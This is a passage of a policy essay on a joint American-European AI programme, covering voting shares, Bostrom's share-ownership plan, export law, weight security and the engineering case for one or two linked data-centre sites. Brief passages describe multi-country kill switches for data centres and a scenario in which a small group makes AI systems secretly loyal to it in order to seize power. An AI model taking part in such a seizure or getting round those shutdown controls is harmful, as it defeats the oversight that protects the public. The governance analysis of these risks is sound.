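Under a simple majority weighted by contribution, the United States could outvote Europe on every decision because it would pay 60% of the budget. One vote per country, the rule in CERN's Council, would let European countries paying 40% decide how to spend the American share, and Congress would never accept that. A two-thirds rule is the only one of the three that both sides could plausibly sign.

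Europe's veto would be fragile if its governments voted separately. The United States would have 60% of the votes and need only 6.7 percentage points more to reach two-thirds. Germany would have 9.6 points, so an American president could get a decision through by offering it a data centre. France's 6.4 points would fall just short. The EU should therefore cast its 40% as a single vote. Its governments would have to agree on a position before each important meeting, which would be slow, so the two-thirds rule should apply only to a few subjects, such as the budget, new members and the release of powerful models.

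Giving both members a veto can also produce deadlock. Intelsat could turn to Canada, Japan and Australia when the Americans and Europeans disagreed, but a body with two members has nobody to break a tie. To keep the laboratory running during a budget dispute, the treaty could continue last year's budget, adjusted for inflation, until the members agree on a new one. If they disagree about releasing a model, the safer default is not to release it.

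If Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea also joined and paid in proportion to output, the United States would have 48% of the votes, the EU 33% and the other four 19%. The rest could outvote the United States by 52 to 48. The EU would hold barely more than a third of the votes, so it could lose its veto if the euro fell slightly. Washington would probably ask for a guaranteed minimum share, as it did in 1964, and the EU should ask for one too.

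### Bostrom's alternative: buy shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that governments may not need a joint laboratory. Under his proposal, private companies would go on developing AI but open their ownership to investors around the world. Governments, pension funds and individuals could buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Companies could reserve shares with extra votes for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. The US government would regulate the companies and promise not to nationalise them or impose punitive taxes. The companies could also put some data centres abroad, which would make them harder to seize.

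Bostrom mainly argues that property law is older and more reliable than a new treaty. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and the other countries then have no remedy in American courts. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue for it. Wide ownership would also give influential people in many countries a reason to oppose a seizure, and might make rival governments slightly less eager to race. The arrangement is close to what already exists, so it could start quickly, and it would need little or no public money.

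Bostrom also argues that his plan for share ownership would be fairer than a purely American government project. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, he scores the American project at 0.96, because 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it. Share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. But a joint American and European programme would include nearly 10% of the world's people and score about 0.90 by the same method. Bostrom's plan is therefore no fairer than a joint programme on this measure, and both would leave out most of the world's people.

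In the comments below the paper, a reader who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic objected that the plan would legitimise enormous gains for founders and early investors who, in the reader's view, had made the world less safe. Someone replied that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily, as long as the rates stayed well below confiscatory levels.

Shares protect an investor's money but not its access to AI. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, a European government with a stake in the company would have lost access to the models despite keeping its shares. American security reviews can also limit foreign investors' voting rights and access to information. A minority shareholder could not make a company pay for independent testing or give computing time to universities. Buying shares is a reasonable way for a government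 to gain from the AI boom, but it would do little for most purposes of a public programme.

### Secrets and American law

The most serious technical objection to a joint laboratory is that its work could leak. Bostrom thinks an international staff, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, would make it very hard to prevent the theft of code, methods or *weights* (the numbers that make up a finished model). MacAskill would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key or file, so that unlocking a model would require two-thirds of them to agree.

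Splitting a model this way protects stored copies. It is less useful once the model is running, because the chips then need the weights in a usable form. It cannot protect methods, because researchers remember them. A joint laboratory would share this problem with American AI companies, which employ people from all over the world, many of whom later move to competitors. A government laboratory might even be more secure than a company if it vetted its staff thoroughly, but doing so in a dozen countries would slow down hiring.

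American law is a more certain obstacle. Hadshar reports that arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Under similar rules for civilian technology, showing controlled information to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even inside the United States. A French engineer in a joint laboratory might therefore need an American licence to read a colleague's code. Hadshar suggests limiting full membership to the Five Eyes, which already share secrets, but that would exclude every country in the EU.

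Congress could write a general exemption for the laboratory's staff, though this would take time. The United States, Britain and Australia agreed in 2021 to share advanced military technology, but Washington did not exempt its two partners from many of its arms-export licences until 2024. European lawyers should treat the exemption as part of the founding agreement.

The partners could also decide in advance what they will not share. Intelsat's members had free use of inventions from its contracts, except those concerning rockets, because rocket technology was too close to missile technology. Space station partners exchange the information they need to connect their modules and can keep the modules' internal designs to themselves. Under an AI agreement, the partners could share test results, safety methods and research on how models work, while each side kept its most capable models on its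 own computers. This would suit a safety institute but not a laboratory that trains frontier models, whose methods and weights are its product.

### Can Europe rely on the United States?

European governments have good reasons to doubt an American promise. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after victory. Congress ended that cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Bostrom uses this case to argue for relying on property rights rather than international agreements. The timing is also a warning, since the United States withdrew after the joint project had succeeded, when it needed Britain less.

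Satellites are a milder example. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch Symphonie, their own communications satellite. The United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially, which protected Intelsat. European governments responded by developing the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979. AI chips now give Washington the same kind of control that rockets did then, but Europe would need much longer to replace the chips.

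MacAskill would give the partners physical safeguards. He would split the weights, place half of the computers abroad, and install kill switches that the leaders of all founding countries could use. Bostrom describes a version in which data centres keep running only while they receive coded messages from enough countries. With a threshold of two-thirds, for example, no single government could shut the data centres down, but a large group could.

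The American military would be reluctant to depend on computers that foreigners could turn off. The off switches might also fail, because a government that had seized a data centre would have time and experts to bypass them. Putting computers in Europe is a simpler safeguard, because if the partnership broke down, Europe would keep the computers and people who knew how to use them.

Americans have doubts about Europe as well. An American negotiator could reasonably ask who would guarantee Europe's 40% after 2034, when the next EU budget ends. A treaty contribution from national governments would be a better guarantee than a line in the EU budget.

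### What each side would want

Europe would want a guaranteed supply of chips, continued access to the best models, and a real say in how the partners use them. It would also want data centres and research jobs at home, and enough knowledge to continue alone if the United States left. European voters would object if most of their 40% went to American companies, but the need for chips would make such spending hard to avoid.

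The leading country's motive for sharing is less obvious. Hadshar points out that the United States shared satellites with little pressure from its allies, because it wanted to win over other countries and needed them to host ground stations. It has similar reasons today. China's new AI organisation in Shanghai is recruiting developing countries, and an American offer would be more attractive if it came with European partners. The United States also depends on allies for chips much more than it did for satellites.

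MacAskill adds that a joint project could attract researchers who would not work for a purely American one, and that allies could threaten to withhold equipment or build a rival. He acknowledges that those threats are hard to believe at present, but expects governments to behave differently if they become convinced that AGI is close. He thinks American leaders are more likely to regard AI as a very important technology comparable to electricity, in which case sharing the cost would matter more to them.

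Cost-sharing is a weak argument for the smaller programmes. Europe's share of the small one would be $2 billion a year, too little to matter to the US Treasury. Its share of the large one would be $40 billion, enough to interest any American president, but Europe would struggle to pay it. That is about €37 billion, more than half of what the latest EU budget plan would spend on competitiveness, research and security together.

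The United States would have more to gain from a small programme for safety research. An accident with a model built on one side of the Atlantic could hurt people on the other, so both sides benefit from better tests, whichever side develops the tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has already shown that a foreign public body can test leading American models. A joint programme could do this on a larger scale without asking companies to give up their business or the US government to share its most sensitive technology.

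The two sides could start with an executive agreement, which the United States used for the space station and which does not need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A first term of five years would cover one generation of chips. Each side would buy its own machines, exchange computing time, and set aside the money for the whole term before placing its first order. The United States would grant export licences for all five years at once. To avoid a repeat of 1946, when the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain, the agreement should also let each side keep the computers on its territory and a full copy of the joint research to date if either partner leaves.

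## One central facility or two regional ones

A joint American and European programme could house all its AI chips at one shared site or build a site on each side of the Atlantic. Either option could involve one organisation or several. A single laboratory with one budget and director can run two linked sites, and rival teams can share one facility, as physicists do at CERN. The choice of one site or two depends a lot on how much distance between chips impairs a training run. Recent experiments suggest that the effect is smaller than most engineers used to think.

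### Why chips work better side by side

Each training step uses one batch of data to update the model. Every chip needs that update before it starts the next step, so one slow connection can delay all the chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a hypothetical 100-day run with 1.8 million steps of about five seconds each.

Some ways of dividing the work among chips work much better over long distances than others. Chips that share a single multiplication have to exchange results many times within each step, which works only over short, fast cables. Under *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds its own copy of the model, processes different data and exchanges results with the other groups once per step, which is usually feasible between distant buildings.

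Meta already splits training across buildings, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several. Only 11.3% of the data traffic passes between buildings. Meta expects its next runs to span regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, because local grids cannot power enough chips in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, but the distances between them are not public, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

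### What distance costs

In 2025 Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first with all of them in Chicago and then with half in Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The divided system ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, even though a signal took 21 milliseconds to travel there and back.

Epoch AI's hypothetical run is far larger, using ten gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Comparing results between sites would take less than a quarter of a second per step, so the run would last at most 5% longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. These figures are calculated, and nobody has attempted a run on that scale.

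Linking sites across the Atlantic is harder. Each link in Epoch AI's network would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a transatlantic cable with a capacity of 200 terabits per second, but Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters. MAREA could carry the updates for a two-trillion-parameter model, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, in about 0.16 seconds, and the signal's return trip would add roughly 0.07 seconds. That just meets the same quarter-second limit, but only if the programme rents the entire cable.

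A method from Google DeepMind called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication", needs much less capacity. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before comparing it with the others. The sites then calculate an average change:

average change = mean over all sites of (model before these steps − that site's model after them)

They use this to update the shared model, and every site continues from the new version. Comparing copies once every 500 steps instead of at every step cuts the traffic 500-fold.

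*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four American regions, using links of only 2–5 gigabits per second. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), models of up to nine billion parameters performed as well as conventionally trained ones. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes one training run across public supercomputers in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Its model had 0.6 billion parameters, and Behemoth has over 3,000 times as many.

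The looser coupling makes training less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), dividing a run among eight groups of chips with DiLoCo has the same effect as cutting computing by a factor of 1.5. If each doubling of the number of groups reduces efficiency by the same proportion, two sites would need about 14% more computing than one to get the same result. Google's newer results suggest that the loss may be smaller for large models.

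These losses are easier to judge as delays. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, so a site half as large as the record stands where the record stood seven months before. More generally:

months behind = 7 × log₂(record capacity ÷ usable capacity)

Suppose that the partners could afford one site that matched the record but built two half-size sites instead.

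| How the two sites work | Usable capacity for one run | Delay compared with a single site |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 50% | 7 months |
| Together, comparing results occasionally (DiLoCo) | about 87% | 6 weeks |
| Together, comparing results at every step (Nvidia's test) | 96% | 12 days |

If the partners split the chips 60 to 40 to match their payments and did not link the sites, the American site would be about five months behind and the European site about nine.

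The seven-month delay is an average. Epoch AI tested how errors in its data might affect the trend, and the results imply a delay of between five and ten months for a half-size site. The delay also varies over time because the record rises in jumps. Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and nothing much larger to open until the second half of 2027. A site half that size would have held the record in early March 2026, so it is nine months behind now and could be 18 months behind in September 2027.

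A delay in hardware need not delay models by the same amount. Half of the Centre for Future Generations' cluster could still complete a run of 10^26 operations in about six days, and that is more computation than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took. Small experiments can run at either site without a link between them. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by producing answers that a program grades, is also easy to split between sites. One site can generate answers with a copy of the model that is a few updates old while the other trains the model.

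### What one region can power

Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest AI data centre by electrical capacity, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The small programme needs half a gigawatt, which would fit easily on one site. The middle programme would need a site slightly bigger than New Carlisle is now. The large programme, at nine gigawatts or more, would fill four sites of Fairwater's planned size.

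Epoch AI finds that the record for power capacity at a single site doubles every ten months. The record for computing grows faster because newer chips do more with the same electricity. At that pace, a nine-gigawatt site would be possible around the middle of 2029. Epoch AI's older forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, was more cautious, projecting one to five gigawatts for a single campus by 2030 and two to 45 gigawatts for a network of sites.

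A second region helps mainly because grid connections are slow. In the United States, requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months, about as long as a generation of chips stays useful. Utilities also prefer several smaller customers to one very large one that might go bankrupt. A government could override some of these obstacles. Berg and Ho calculated that bringing planned sites in Texas or Pennsylvania up to 7.4 gigawatts would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's.

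Europe would gain more from sharing the computing load. The only European site in Epoch AI's June list of large data centres is at Sines in Portugal. It had the equivalent of 32,000 H100s in April 2026 and should have 470,000 by late 2027, with Microsoft as the user. Even in the middle programme, Europe's two-fifths share would need a site bigger than the expanded Sines.

### One place to guard or to rob

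A single site needs only one fence and one vetting office, so the partners can spend more on each. It also gives a foreign intelligence service one obvious target. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that a central project might attract more determined attacks earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging reduces the weaknesses that depend on the number of security systems, but it may not reduce those that depend on the number of employees and buildings.

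Linked sites that use data parallelism are vulnerable to theft because each holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief can target the less secure one. Engineers could instead put some of the model's layers in America and the rest in Europe, which is called *pipeline parallelism*. Neither site would then hold the whole model during training, so neither government could take it. Li and colleagues find that this can suit models made of many specialised parts, but it tolerates long distances less well than data parallelism does. Somebody would also have to assemble the model before using it.

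Separate sites protect data better. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) describes how the three laboratories that maintain America's nuclear weapons train models together. Each laboratory keeps its restricted data on site and shares only the model's weights. A European site could use hospital records in the same way without sending them to America. But models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so the partners would have to check what could be recovered from the weights.

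A second site also protects against failures that stop a whole building, such as fires and blackouts. It isn't needed for most of the protection against faulty chips, which engineers can get by dividing one building's chips into loosely coupled groups. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed about once a year. The system did useful work 58% of the time when all the chips worked as one group, 70% with two loosely coupled groups and 88% with eight.

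### The host's advantage

If the only site were in the United States, the American government would control the grid connection, the visas and the courts. Weighted voting would protect the Europeans only while the United States respected the treaty. A European host government would have similar powers over American chips, so Congress would probably insist on an American site.

MacAskill's plan deliberately accepts an unequal arrangement because, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), leaving daily control to the United States would make the project more feasible and less bureaucratic. But having so little daily control gives the other partners more reason to want a data centre on their own territory.

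Two sites under separate management also risk duplicating each other's work. In Tadepalli's model of research progress, a laboratory with half the staff and half the chips makes half as much progress. Two such laboratories would lose nothing if they divided the problems between them, but would waste half of their combined effort if they both worked through the same list. Real laboratories would fall somewhere in between, and would duplicate more work the more they kept secret from each other.

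Two regional facilities might also race each other. Hadshar and Davidson think rivalry can make laboratories neglect safety, but can also give them reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research. Teams inside a single project can race too. Public laboratories don't have to win customers, which should weaken the pressure to race, though ministers like to be able to say their country was first.

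A similar facility abroad can also weaken the case for a programme at home, as the Large Hadron Collider did for the Superconducting Super Collider. A government looking for savings could propose joining the other side's laboratory instead of funding its own. The case for this is weaker if one organisation runs both sites, because each side has promised the other its half of the chips.

### Two teams on one machine

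CERN gets independent results without paying for a second collider. The Large Hadron Collider has two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, which study the same kinds of collisions at opposite sides of the ring. They use different magnets and software, and each belongs to a separate collaboration of about 3,000 scientists. The materials for each detector cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs, a small fraction of what CERN spent on the collider they share.

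In July 2012 both teams at CERN announced a new particle, which turned out to be the Higgs boson. Their measurements of its mass agreed to within about 1%, so hardly anyone suspected a fault in one detector. But chance can still mislead two teams at once. In December 2015 both reported hints of another particle, about six times as heavy, and theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it before the signal disappeared with more data the following summer.

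An AI laboratory could copy this arrangement by giving two teams separate code and managers and having them take turns using the whole cluster. Many runs would take only a few days, so neither team would wait long. The extra cost would be mostly for staff, because the teams would share the chips, which are the expensive part, as the accelerator is at CERN.

The comparison with ATLAS and CMS works better for measurement than for construction. Both experiments were looking for the same particle, so if their results had disagreed, at least one would have been wrong. Two teams that train different models will get different results even if neither makes a mistake. They would learn more by exchanging models and looking for dangerous behaviour in each other's. Teams that share training data and methods may still overlook the same fault, and a second team training powerful models creates a second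 opportunity for an accident. It may therefore be safer for a frontier laboratory to have one team build the models and an independent team, with its own budget and equal access, test them.

Both teams would still depend on the same host. Putting the testers at the other site would solve that problem, because a government that interfered with one team could not easily silence the other.

### The case for a single exclusive project

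Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argue for an exclusive project in one secure international facility. They argue that an AI system could improve rapidly and become dangerous during training, so testing it afterwards may be too late. Somebody must therefore watch every large training run and be able to stop it, which they think is possible only if all such runs happen in one place and governments ban them everywhere else.

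Member states would tell cloud companies to refuse training runs above a fixed size and would control the sale of AI chips. The facility would stay off the internet, vet its scientists strictly and divide them into separate groups. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and expand them only after proving them safe. Members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries.

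Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of about 10^24 operations, which would now be hard to enforce. A thousand H100s can perform that many in about a month, and by Epoch AI's count the world had bought the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025. Inspectors would have to watch thousands of owners. Hausenloy and colleagues expect better algorithms to make small runs more powerful, so they propose lowering the limit over time, which would give inspectors even more owners to watch.

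The Manhattan Project is also a weaker precedent for secrecy than it looks. It kept its purpose from the public despite employing 130,000 people, but not from the Soviet Union, whose agents included Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who passed on the design of the bomb.

Hausenloy and colleagues admit that concentrating safety research in one place could slow it down, since separate groups would try different ideas. They also see no need to move every researcher to the site. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own research, with somewhat less security and control. Their argument therefore supports a single authority more strongly than a single facility.

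The case for a monopoly is strong if training itself can be catastrophic and every country with enough chips takes part. A project of the United States and Europe alone would leave out China, which would continue training. The West would then have the disadvantages of a monopoly without the safety that Hausenloy and colleagues hope to gain. A narrower ban might be easier to negotiate. One paper in Forethought's series proposes restricting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting.

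### The case against one Western project

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that moving all Western development of artificial general intelligence into one project would do more harm than good. They call their analysis rough and the answer very uncertain.

Their main worry is that a merged project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitors with the skill and motive to expose misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems widely or cheaply. It would probably work closely with the US government, which would leave fewer independent institutions to restrain either of them. At worst, a small group could secretly make the systems loyal to itself and use them to seize control of the country. Rules and oversight could reduce the danger, but the project might become powerful enough to ignore them.

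They are less sure about the effect on the race with China. Pooling all the chips could increase America's lead and give it time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But bureaucracy could slow the work enough to lose that lead, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or trying harder to steal the results.

This is a good argument against compulsory pooling of the companies' chips, but it has little force against the small and middle programmes. Those would leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in business and add a public laboratory that could check the companies' claims, so power would be slightly less concentrated. Sharing the programme with Europe would help further, because two governments are less likely to agree to misuse it than one is to misuse it alone. The large programme is a borderline case because, at $100 billion a year, it could outspend OpenAI or Anthropic. It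 would need strong outside oversight even if no company had to close.

The two cases conflict less than they seem to because they focus on different dangers. Hausenloy and colleagues fear mainly that a laboratory will lose control of its AI, while Hadshar and Davidson are mainly concerned that the few people in charge of an AI will abuse it. A government's choice should depend partly on which danger it thinks is more likely. Hausenloy and colleagues' remedy requires a worldwide ban on private training, which nobody can enforce at present, so Hadshar and Davidson's warning is more useful for designing a programme now.

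### Designs in between

The Centre for Future Generations proposed in 2024 to spread its 200,000 GB200s over at most five campuses with fast links between them. Five countries could then each host a campus, and each campus would need around 130 megawatts, which is far easier to find than 670 megawatts in one place. A campus working alone would be about 16 months behind a single site with all the chips. The five could probably work as one over dedicated fibre with a loss of around 5%, because Epoch AI's network would be at least as long and have more than four times as many sites. The seven planned gigafactories are a poor substitute, since separate companies will probably run them and have paying customers for the chips.

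Hardware differences between sites are also less of a problem than they were. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained a model on two types of Google chip. The slowest groups of chips ran up to 18% behind the fastest, but the model was about as good as when every group waited for the slowest. The partners could therefore spread the cost by replacing their chips in different years and still train together.

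Hadshar and Davidson describe two ways to divide the work instead of the hardware. A central project could do only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, then share models with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several laboratories could keep working separately but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The approval system would suit a joint American and European programme better, because it would cost little and let each side keep its secrets.

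A single large campus still has practical advantages. Long links add points of failure, and each site needs its own permits and workers. A single campus can also use any method that works across distant sites, and it may be the only place to run a future method that needs constant communication. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites up to about a gigawatt and to use networks of sites above ten gigawatts.

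A European laboratory with the small programme's budget should follow that advice and build one campus where the grid can supply half a gigawatt. If no country can offer that by the time the chips arrive, a few linked campuses would be a good second choice.

A computing service for scientists does not need a central facility. Existing supercomputer centres could occasionally combine for a larger run, as centres in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States have done. However, the largest models trained over the internet by late 2025 had used only about a thousandth of the computing used for the leading models.

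Safety research benefits most from two sites under separate management. Testing a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so repeating the tests at a second site would add little cost, and a second opinion is valuable when a company or government would prefer a reassuring answer. An American and a European institute could test the same models separately and compare results only after both had finished, as the ATLAS and CMS experiments at CERN do with their data.

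A joint frontier laboratory should have one budget and one research plan but two linked sites, each with a complete copy of the work. Nvidia's test and DiLoCo suggest that the second site would delay the largest training runs by two weeks to two months, if the methods work at full scale across an ocean. That delay is reasonable for Europe to accept in exchange for protection against being shut out. The United States has less to gain, so Europe may have to pay for the cable.
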